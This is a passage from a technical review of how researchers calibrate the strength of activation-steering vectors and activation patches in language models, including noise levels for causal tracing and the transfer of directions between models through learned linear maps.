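Several recent methods rotate the activation toward the steering direction and keep its length fixed, on the theory that an unusual length makes the generated text worse. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by rotating each activation to a target cosine and then multiplying its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's and the average gain on the four steering tasks in percentage points.

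| Target cosine | Perplexity, length unchanged | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, length unchanged | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20 percent longer cut perplexity from 152 times its normal value to 84 times, but the model is about equally useless at either level. The task gain at 0.7 is also lower than at 0.3. Around 0.3, where steering works well and does little damage, the extra length made almost no difference.

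Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity to hold both the concept and the rest of the context. A simpler explanation is that the extra length makes the contributions of later branches relatively smaller, which helps if the steered input causes those branches to write unhelpful content. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Adding a steering vector lengthens the activation. An activation perpendicular to the vector grows by 5 percent when moved to a cosine of 0.3 with it, and by 40 percent when moved to 0.7. With the same target cosine at every token, additions did much less damage than norm-preserving rotations at high strengths. Shrinking the activation back to its original length after a fixed addition changed little. Keeping the norm fixed therefore has no clear benefit for a single moderate edit.

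Many simultaneous edits behave differently. In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) added three vectors to the attention outputs of 12 consecutive layers in Qwen3.5 4B. The norm of the stream rose to 3.4 times its usual value, and the probability of the most likely next token fell from 43 to 11 percent in one example. With three directions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 92 percent without steering to 4 percent. A version that kept the length of each attention output fixed scored 98 percent.

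That version also made the three directions perpendicular to one another and tapered the strength across layers, so the norm is not the only difference. To reach 3.4 times its usual length, the stream must have gained content at least 2.4 times as long as the original activation. Limiting the norm is useful against additions of that size, but the result is weak evidence that it would help with a 20 percent increase.

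The damage can vary even when length and cosine are fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva kept both constant and rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by about another 22 percent. The damage was greatest when they rotated it toward the directions in which activations normally vary most.

### Standard deviations along the steering direction

An activation's projection onto a steering direction is its component along that direction, h · v̂. If σ is the standard deviation of this number over many prompts, a researcher can set the strength to z standard deviations:

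h ← h + z · σ · v̂

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used this unit to make LLaMA models more truthful. They found the attention heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted each head's output by a chosen number of standard deviations along its truthful direction. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent on a benchmark of common misconceptions. They had no theoretical argument for the best number of standard deviations and recommended finding it by trial and error.

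The same formula works on the residual stream. Suppose activations have a norm of 100 in two models, but their projections have a standard deviation of 8 in one and 0.8 in the other. A shift of two standard deviations is then 16 percent of the norm in the first model and 1.6 percent in the second. A component that is the same in every activation increases the norm but not the standard deviation, so measuring strength in standard deviations avoids a major weakness of relative strength.

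Some evidence suggests that Gemma 3 12B is a case of this kind. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, within sets of similar texts, the variance per dimension averages about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Combined with the norms that Lim and colleagues measured at nearby layers, these variances imply that a typical deviation from the mean is about 80 percent as long as a typical activation in Llama but only 6 to 9 percent as long in Gemma. The Llama percentage is 9 to 12 times the Gemma percentage, which is close to the gap in calibrated relative strength. This estimate combines different layers and prompts, and the spread along one steering direction can differ from the average over all dimensions.

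The distance between the two class averages divided by σ is called d′. If d′ is 3, adding the full difference of means shifts an activation by three standard deviations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that d′ correlates with three measures of how well a behaviour responds to steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds no such relationship across 50 behaviours, where the separation between positive and negative examples explained 0.2 percent of the variation in steering performance. The paper includes a warning against using easily computed statistics of this kind to choose coefficients. Its tests used the size of the separation rather than its ratio to the spread, which may explain the disagreement.

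Neither result shows whether different models need the same number of standard deviations. A behaviour can be easy to steer and still need an unusually large or small shift. The size of a standard deviation also depends heavily on the calibration text. A sentiment direction has a much smaller σ on software manuals than on film reviews, so the same z would give a weaker edit if σ were measured on the manuals.

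### Multiples of a feature's activation

Sparse autoencoder features provide another scale. Each feature has an activation value that measures how strongly it is present at a token, and researchers often record the highest value seen in a large body of text. They can then express steering strength as a multiple of that maximum.

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B talk about the Eiffel Tower by adding one feature's direction at layer 15. The feature's maximum activation was 4.77. Coefficients below 5 had almost no effect, and coefficients well above 10 made the model repeat fragments such as "E E E E". The best coefficient was 8.5, or 1.8 times the maximum. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times the maximum in a Claude model. That range would be about 24 to 48 in Louapre's experiment, where coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The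 multiple evidently doesn't transfer between these two setups, although the comparison is less direct because Anthropic set its feature to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

Louapre estimates from the opening lines of *Moby-Dick* that the vector's length, 8.5, is about half the norm of a typical activation at that layer. Other studies found smaller norms at nearby layers, which would make the vector about as long as a typical activation. The ratio to the feature's maximum activation avoids this uncertainty, but it depends on how the autoencoder's developers scaled its features and how much text they searched for the maximum.

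The best strength also varied with the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11. Rescaling the coefficient by one fixed number per model cannot remove this variation.

### Matching the change in the output

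The previous units all measure an edit where it enters the model, but edits of equal size can have very different effects on the output. *How Far Can You Steer?* added vectors for one behaviour at a relative strength of 0.2 and measured the effect on other behaviours. The average change in answer probability was about 3.6 percentage points at 42 percent of the model's depth, but 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths tested.

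The usual measure of change in the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For next-token probabilities p before the edit and q after it, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) · ln(p(token) / q(token))

The KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities before and after an edit is zero if the edit doesn't change them. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and an edit changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. Researchers usually average it over many pieces of ordinary text.

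For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength:

KL ≈ ½ · C · α²

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) derives this for diffusion language models, but the argument only requires a smooth function from activations to token scores, so it also applies to ordinary language models. The constant C depends on how strongly the later layers carry the edit through to the scores and how much the probabilities change with those scores. If C is 100 times larger in one model, a tenth of the strength produces the same divergence in that model.

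The rule also helps find the right strength from a few measurements, because the square root of the divergence is roughly proportional to α. Suppose relative strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 give divergences of 0.02 and 0.08 nats, and the target is 0.045 nats. The square roots are 0.141, 0.283 and 0.212. The target's square root is halfway between the other two, so the estimated strength is 0.15.

Sadeghi and Becker used this method in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B to test whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering toward it. They compared directions at equal KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences, because at equal length one direction might disrupt the model more than another. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of the difference-of-means direction.

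For each model and concept, they set the target divergence to the one that the difference of means produced at a relative strength of 0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma. Their experiment therefore compares directions within a model and does not show what happens when different models receive the same divergence. The lower strength for Gemma fits its low tolerance in the earlier calibration.

KL matching is also useful for control experiments. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a random vector of the same length as a steering vector is too weak a control, because it is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses and so usually does less damage. The paper instead adjusts the random vector's length until it changes the output as much as the real edit does, as measured by a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

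*How Far Can You Steer?* made a similar comparison for 109 combinations of layer and coefficient. It scaled random vectors until the divergence they caused on prompts about other behaviours was within 10 percent of the steering vector's. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the random vectors raised it by an average of at most 1.4 points in any of the four models. Vectors that disrupt unrelated text about equally can therefore have very different effects on the target behaviour.

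Another option is to penalize the divergence. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) starts from the problem of maximizing a reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets how much reward justifies one nat of change. This divergence is summed over the whole generated text, so an average of 0.02 nats per token becomes 4 nats over 200 tokens.

KL divergence does not depend on the model's internal scale or on assumptions about normalization, so it also works for OLMo 2. However, it isn't completely comparable across families. Tokenizers split text differently, so the same divergence per token can mean a different amount of change per sentence.

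### Response curves in theory and practice

The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts how both the benefit and the damage change with strength. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Cross-entropy, the average prediction error whose exponential is perplexity, rises as a square near zero:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · V · α²

V measures how unevenly the steering vector shifts the scores of the tokens the model would normally predict. There is no term proportional to α because the theory assumes the model is perfectly trained, so any small change can only make its predictions worse.

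A smooth S-shaped curve is approximately straight over a short range, so halving the strength near zero halves the benefit. It also cuts the damage to a quarter, which favours weak edits if the benefit is large enough to notice. In generated text it may not be, because a concept's words can become several times more likely and still be too unlikely to appear.

At very large strengths, the theory for real transformers predicts that the final normalization leaves only the steering direction, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and the damage levels off. Matching by KL divergence fails in that range because a vector 100 times as long as the activation has nearly the same divergence as one 1,000 times as long.

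The cross-entropy curves had the predicted shape in all eleven models tested. The concept curves were less regular. They matched the S-shape more often than not, with the worst matches in early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. One dip in the curve for "evil" in Gemma 3 1B was partly a scoring error, because the judge model had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise instruction to the judge removed much of the dip.

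The theory does not give V or the position of the S-curve for a new model, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a two-step search. The researcher first finds the strength at which the text visibly degenerates, then searches lower strengths for the one with the largest concept effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

### Staying within a capability budget

*How Far Can You Steer?*, published in November 2026, applies such a limit to performance on standard tests. It covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with seven behaviours such as flattery and refusal, each steered in both directions. The procedure has four steps:

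1. Compute a difference-of-means vector from one set of examples.
2. Choose the layer with the largest effect on a second set.
3. At that layer, test coefficients from −2 to 2 and measure accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. Keep a coefficient only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays within the budget for all three tests, and choose the one with the largest behavioural effect.
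4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then measure both the behaviour and the accuracy on new questions.

An operating point survived if the behavioural effect was still reliably above zero and the accuracy loss still within the budget.

| Budget | Nonzero choices | Behaviour held up | Accuracy held up | Both held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
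| 5 points | 56 of 56 | not given | not given | 43 (76.8%) |

With a budget of 1 point, 32 of the 56 searches found no useful coefficient and left the model unsteered. The average behavioural effect was stable, at 12.5 percentage points during selection and 12.4 on new questions. Most failures at this budget came from the accuracy requirement.

Many of those failures may reflect statistical uncertainty. Suppose an edit changes whether 6 percent of 1,500 answers are correct, equally often for better and for worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence bound on the change is at least 1 point below zero, so the edit fails a 1-point budget. Selection adds to the failures because it favours coefficients that did well by chance on the first set of questions. The paper warns that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds.

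With a budget of 3 points, 12 of 14 operating points survived in Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 in Mistral. MMLU was often the limiting test for Llama 3.1, while a test of everyday reasoning often limited the other three models. A budget based on a single test could therefore change which model seems to tolerate steering best.

A budget also protects only the abilities it includes. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent. In free-form answers, hallucination increased slightly whether the model was steered toward it or away from it.

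### Cost, assumptions and circularity

| Unit | What it equalizes | What it requires | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative strength | Length relative to a typical activation | Norms on calibration text | The norm reflects what later layers respond to |
| Target cosine | Final alignment with the direction | Each token's norm and starting cosine | Later branches respond only to direction |
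| Standard deviations | Shift relative to normal variation | Projections on varied text | The text varies in relevant ways |
| Multiple of maximum activation | Feature strength relative to its natural peak | A trained sparse autoencoder | Peaks are comparable between models |
| KL divergence | Change in predictions on chosen text | Several strengths tested on that text | The text captures the relevant side effects |
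| Capability budget | Largest accepted loss on chosen tests | Several strengths tested on every question | The tests cover the relevant abilities |

The first three units need little more than one pass over a calibration set. Sadeghi and Becker's KL matching ran six strengths on 200 sentences, which took 1,200 short passes for each direction. The frontier study chose a coefficient using 4,418 test questions, so its eight nonzero coefficients required more than 35,000 answers for each model and behaviour. The units that need less compute are still useful for choosing which strengths to test. Louapre, for example, limited the search to vectors no longer than a typical activation.

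Calibrating on an effect makes it impossible to study that effect. If a researcher adjusts the strength in each model until half the answers are refusals, the equal refusal rates are not evidence that the models are equally easy to steer. KL matching on neutral text avoids this problem, as long as the text has little to do with the target behaviour. A sentiment vector, for example, also changes the predicted adjectives in ordinary sentences, so part of what is counted as a side effect is the intended effect.

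KL matching would also hide some differences between models that a researcher may want to explain. If Gemma 3's later layers amplify edits more than Llama's, matching the divergence gives Gemma a smaller edit and removes the difference in effect on the output.

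## Patching magnitudes within and between models

A patch between two runs of the same model, at the same layer and token position, needs no coefficient because both activations have the same scale. Magnitude matters when researchers add noise, scale the difference between the two activations up or down, substitute zeros or averages, or move activations between layers or models.

### The size of an ordinary patch

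If two activations both have length L and their cosine similarity is s, replacing one with the other moves the stream by

L · √(2(1 − s))

Given the similarities Jeong measured between unrelated sentences, this distance is 101 percent of the activation norm in Mistral 7B and 8 percent in the base Gemma 3 1B. In both models, the patch replaces everything that distinguishes one prompt from the other at that position. The size of a full patch therefore scales with the content-bearing norm, unlike that of a steering vector with fixed relative strength.

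*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary. The two edits differ only in sign, so they have the same length, but they can have very different effects.

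A partial or amplified patch moves the activation by a fraction or a multiple t of the full distance:

h ← h_A + t · (h_B − h_A)

The number t has no unit, so its meaning doesn't change when the whole model is uniformly rescaled. However, t does not measure how far the activation rotates. If h_A and h_B are equally long, t = 0.5 rotates the activation half as far as a full patch does. If h_B is ten times as long as h_A and at right angles to it, t = 0.5 rotates the activation by 84 degrees, compared with 90 for a full patch.

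Researchers also scale or patch the output of a single branch, such as an MLP. In Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, the result depends on whether the hook comes before or after the normalization of that output. If the hook comes before, even dividing the output by 100 changes almost nothing, because the normalization restores its length. Setting the output to exactly zero, however, removes the branch's whole contribution.

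### Noise in causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used noise to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
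3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one clean activation back, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

The noise added to each entry was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text. Across 1,000 facts the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

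If the embedding entries average about zero, noise of 3σ is three times as long as the embedding, a relative strength of 3, and turns the embedding by about 72 degrees. Noise of 1σ turns it by 45 degrees, and Meng and colleagues found that this changed the answers too little for the method to work. Uniform noise between −3σ and +3σ, which has a standard deviation of 1.7σ, gave usable but smaller effects.

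The right amount of noise, in absolute terms, depends on the model. Meng and colleagues set it to 0.025 for EleutherAI's GPT-J and 0.03 for its GPT-NeoX, to match the size of each model's embeddings. Later papers kept the factor of three but measured σ differently. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) uses the observed variance of embedding activations in GPT-J. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates σ once per model from the embeddings of subject tokens. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the embedding matrix.

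### Noise after Gemma's embedding multiplier

The last of these recipes would fail in Gemma if the noise enters after the embedding multiplier. Let σ_E be the standard deviation of the stored table. After the multiplication by √d, the embeddings have a standard deviation of √d · σ_E, but the noise still has one of 3σ_E. Its relative strength is

3σ_E / (√d · σ_E) = 3 / √d

At Gemma 3 12B's width of 3,840, this is 0.048 instead of 3, so the noise is 62 times too weak. It rotates the embedding by 2.8 degrees and is about a twentieth as strong as the 1σ noise that was already too weak in GPT-2 XL. The same mistake would weaken the noise 12-fold in Granite 3.0 8B and 78-fold in Grok-1.

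This is derived from the architecture, and there appears to be no published report of an experiment that went wrong this way. The mistake would still be easy to make. A script that reads σ from the embedding module's weights and adds noise to the module's output is correct for the older Gemma 7B code but wrong for Gemma 3, whose module outputs vectors that have already been multiplied. The opposite error, measuring σ after the multiplication and adding the noise before it, makes the noise 186 times as long as the embedding.

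Noise that is too weak leaves the corrupted run almost identical to the clean one, so restoring an activation has almost nothing to recover. Researchers often report recovery as a percentage:

(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean and corrupted scores differ by only 0.05, a random fluctuation of 0.02 looks like 40 percent recovery. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) had this problem in a control experiment with scrambled text, so it plotted absolute differences instead. Checking that the corrupted run loses the answer would reveal the problem, and measuring σ on real text at the hook where the noise will enter avoids it.

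### Noise or different words

Researchers can avoid choosing a noise level by replacing words in the prompt instead of adding noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares noise of 3σ with swapping the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLPs at a time. The peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

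Noise seems to damage more than the fact under study. In a second task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The attention heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered all of the model's preference for the right name when words had been replaced, but about half of it when noise had been added.

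Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible, though on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise did. They compared the two methods at only one noise level, so their results do not show how weaker noise would change the peaks. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, noise and neutral replacement words gave similar results in late layers but different results in early ones, which are closest to the noise.

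### Zero and mean replacement

Zhang and Nanda extend their warning to any method that gives a model inputs it never receives in normal use, including deleting components. The simplest form of deletion sets an activation to zero. This needs no calibration, since zero is the same at every scale, but no ordinary activation is close to zero. If a researcher zeroes the whole stream at one position in a model like Llama, normalization also returns zero. The attention heads at that position then give all earlier tokens equal weight, and the next branch's output becomes the entire stream.

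Replacing an activation with its average over many texts removes what is specific to the prompt and keeps what the texts have in common. The average is shorter than a typical activation. If the activations have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.25, it is half as long, so later contributions at that position are twice as large relative to the stream.

The difference is larger for single branches. If a branch's outputs have an average similarity of 0.04, their mean is a fifth as long as a typical output. In Llama, mean replacement writes this short vector into the stream. In Gemma, if the same code hooks the branch before the post-branch normalization, the normalization rescales the mean to about full length, so the constant written into the stream is about five times as strong.

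The first token can also distort the mean. In a 100-token prompt where the first token has a norm of 2,480 and the others have norms of 8, the first contributes a vector of length 24.8 to the mean, and the others together contribute at most 7.9. If these two contributions are at right angles, the mean points within 18 degrees of the first token's activation. Inserting this mean at an ordinary position may create a second attention sink. Averaging each position separately, or leaving out position 0, prevents this.

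### Patches between layers

Patchscopes, SelfIE and Activation Oracles insert an activation into a separate prompt and have a language model describe it in words. When the activation comes from a later layer than the one that receives it, its norm is usually too large, because norms grow with depth.

In Gemma 2 27B, the mean residual-stream norm is about 940 after layer 0, 3,300 after layer 12 and 19,400 after layer 31. A contribution of length 3,160 at right angles to the stream would account for the growth between layers 0 and 12, and it would turn the stream by 73 degrees. Replacing the output of layer 0 with an activation from layer 31 would reduce that turn to 9 degrees. The early layers still compute their outputs from the inserted activation, but those outputs hardly affect it.

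In the other direction, when an early activation is patched into a late layer, the outputs of subsequent layers soon outweigh it. After layer 31, the norm grows by about 3.8 percent per layer, so a typical layer has to add a vector of length 740 or more. An activation from layer 0, with length 940, would be only slightly longer than one such vector.

Researchers can correct the length in two ways. One gives the inserted activation the norm of the activation it replaces:

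h_target ← ‖h_target‖ · h_source / ‖h_source‖

The other multiplies it by the ratio of the two layers' reference norms:

h_target ← (m_target / m_source) · h_source

The second version preserves differences in length between source activations. For the patch from layer 31 to layer 0, it multiplies every source activation by about 0.048. The first version can fail badly at a token with massive activations, where it stretches an ordinary activation to hundreds of times its normal length.

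Neither correction changes the activation's direction. The early layers were trained on activations that resemble embeddings, so an activation from layer 31 may still be unlike their usual inputs even if it has the right length.

### Why rescaling is not enough between models

A vector from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries and Gemma 3 12B's stream has 3,840, so adding one to the other is undefined. Granite 3.0 8B's stream also has 4,096 entries, which makes the addition possible, but training gives each model its own arrangement of directions. If the two arrangements are unrelated, a copied vector will typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with the direction it should match. Multiplying the vector by a constant changes its length but not that cosine.

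Researchers therefore learn a map between the two spaces. They run both models on the same texts, record pairs of activations, and fit a matrix M and an offset b so that

h_B ≈ M · h_A + b

The usual method is ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ on large entries in M.

A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels when v is mapped, and Sadeghi and Becker use M · v alone. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead adds the offset to M · v. The offset is unrelated to the concept, and if v has length 1, the offset could easily be longer than M · v. Reversing the sign of the steering coefficient would also reverse the offset. M · v alone is therefore the better choice for steering, but a patch that replaces a whole activation needs the offset.

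### What a linear map does to scale

The map corrects for a uniform difference in scale. If the target's activations are 1,000 times as long, the fitted matrix is about 1,000 times as large, apart from the effect of the penalty, and the mapped vector is in the target's units. Its length is still unreliable, because regression predictions shrink toward the mean when the fit is poor. If an ordinary least-squares fit explains a quarter of the variance, its predictions deviate from the mean by half as much as the real activations do.

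The penalty also shrinks some directions more than others. If the training activations have a total squared variation S along one of their principal directions, the map keeps a share

S / (S + λ)

of it. With λ = 25, this share is 80 percent where S is 100 and 4 percent where S is 1. Suppose that a steering vector lies half in each of two such directions. After the map, almost nothing remains of the second, and the vector points 42 degrees away from where it should. Scaling it back to full length does not repair the angle.

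Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, score a source vector by the fraction of its length that remains after this shrinkage. The score requires no labelled data from the target and tracked transfer success in more than 16,000 runs.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested how much a map between models needs to rescale vectors. For each word, they computed a vector at a given layer pointing in the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a pure rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors for 300 others between 56 pairs of models from different families. At middle depth, the transferred vectors' side effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the target model's own vectors. Ridge regression reached 0.85.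 A rotation that also adjusted for how widely each model's vectors spread in each direction reached 0.84, so nearly all of ridge regression's advantage came from rescaling individual directions.

A rank correlation does not measure the size of an effect. Because a rotation preserves a vector's length, the right length has to be set separately. Murphy and Brostow set it using the median distance of the target's activations from their mean. Measuring from the mean removes the shared component that may make Gemma 3's full norm misleading.

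### How well steering vectors transfer

In November 2026, Armstrong and colleagues published the largest test, which covered all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models from five families. They computed directions for refusal, answer correctness and sentiment in each model and transferred them to the other models. Recovery is the transferred direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction.

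| Text used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| None (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

ARC and TruthfulQA are question-answering tests. The first four result columns except the last show recovery, and the target's own sentiment direction scored 89.5 percent. The choice of text affects recovery more than the model family does. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough for full recovery, and a direction from Llama 3.2 1B could then steer Llama 3.1 70B with 101 percent recovery. The general questions included 600 from ARC, but without the candidate answers that the correctness direction has to judge.

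Transferring a direction has the least practical benefit for refusal, because a researcher who has the harmful and harmless prompts could compute the direction directly in the target model. For correctness and sentiment, the transferred directions did better than anything the researchers could build from the target's unlabelled activations.

The map transferred a direction but not a strength. The researchers scaled every activation to length 1 before fitting the map, then set the length of the added vector as a fraction of the target model's median norm. For each target, they chose the smallest fraction at which adding the model's own direction made it refuse half of a set of harmless prompts. This fraction was 0.1 in Gemma 2 27B, 0.4 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. When task prompts were included in fitting the map, a transferred direction behaved much like the target's own across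 strengths, so a strength calibrated on one would suit the other. Someone with no labelled data for the target would still need another way to find the right strength.

Sadeghi and Becker obtained similar results with maps fitted on neutral text. When they carried truthfulness and sentiment vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the vectors had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own vectors at equal KL divergence. Directions used only to detect a concept kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on texts about the concepts, so some of the loss in steering effect probably comes from the maps.

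The choice of text may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* reports successful transfer of refusal and backdoor removal in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using maps trained on data from each task. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that switch the output language worked well for some languages but not others, with better results for more frequent ones, and vectors for formatting instructions were weaker. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) projected a large model's activations into a smaller one to correct the smaller model's behaviour, but their maps failed when moved from one subject area to another.

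*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map between models on the unembedding vectors, which score output tokens, rather than on activations. The map transferred steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and between sizes of GPT-2. It contains no information about norms in the middle layers, so the steering strength has to be set separately.

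Some results are much weaker. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Agarwal on 20 ordered pairs of models. Translated vectors had a success rate of 71.0 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the target's own vectors and 65.7 percent for the baseline. The advantage of translated vectors was not statistically significant, and even the target's own vectors barely improved on the baseline, so the experiment had little ability to detect good transfer. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Syed in which a mapped misalignment direction changed behaviour about as much as random directions did, a result that would have looked like successful transfer without the random controls.

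Researchers also have to choose which layer of the target model receives the vector. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models, keeps the same relative depth. Its source layer is 20 of 28, so the matching layer in a 32-layer target would be about 23. The paper then scales the mapped vector to a standard length again.

### Models that share a starting point

Models fine-tuned from the same base keep roughly the same directions, so researchers can sometimes copy vectors between them without a map. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested the transfer of trained steering vectors only between versions of the same model (base, instruction-tuned and, for Qwen2.5, math), although it is sometimes cited as showing that they transfer to other models. All versions in a group had the same width and depth.

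The researchers trained vectors for mathematical reasoning at every layer and transferred the whole set to a recipient model. On a scale where 0 is the recipient's performance without vectors and 1 is its performance with its own vectors, the median score across 14 transfers was about 0.34.

| Recipient | Donor | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Base | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base | 0.74 |
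| Llama 3.1 8B base | Instruct | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Instruct | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Math | −0.34 |

In all three groups, vectors moved better from the base model to the instruction-tuned one than the other way. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, found that the reverse direction can also work well. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, vectors from the instruction-tuned version made the base version follow instructions better than the base version's own vectors did. These were differences of means, not trained vectors, and for formatting instructions the coefficient was not fixed. At each token, it was

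α = z̄ − h · v̂

where z̄ is the average projection onto the steering direction when a prompt contains the instruction. An activation that already has the typical projection receives nothing, and one far below it receives a large addition. The formula adapts to each token, but z̄ has the units of the model that supplied it, so it would need measuring again in a model with a different scale.

Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, studied closely related models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a version trained on another model's reasoning. A direction for cognitive biases that controlled the first model did not transfer cleanly to the second under the same protocol. Such a failure is hard to interpret when the scale is fixed, because the direction could be wrong or the strength too small.

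### Whole activations and the first token

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) replaced whole activations instead of adding vectors. A small neural network translated the source model's activation for a question into the target model's space, and the translated vector replaced an activation in the middle of the target. In an early version, the target's prompt was a single token, so the vector landed at position 0 and disrupted attention for the rest of the generated text. Cárdenas Piepereit then switched to replacing the activation at the last token of the prompt "Answer:".

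With that change, the method worked in one of three model pairs. When vectors were transferred from Qwen2 0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the generated text matched the source question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the vector came from a different question. Both transfers into Mistral 7B failed completely, although the translated vectors could be matched to the right question among 20 about half the time. A vector can therefore resemble the right activation without measurably affecting the text.

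Patching position 0 should do more damage in some model families than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's norm can be about 310 times the reference, and replacing its activation with an ordinary one removes the attention sink. Rescaling the replacement to the original norm would not restore the sink, because attention keys depend on the activation's direction. In OLMo 2 7B, where the ratio is at most 1.5, the same patch is a much smaller change. A researcher could mistake the resulting difference in damage for a difference in how well the two models can use activations from another source.

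The first token can also distort the map. Least squares minimizes squared errors, so an activation 310 times as long as the others can count about 96,000 times as much as each of them. A map fitted on all positions would mostly fit the first token. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this by using only the last token of each prompt and scaling its activation to length 1.

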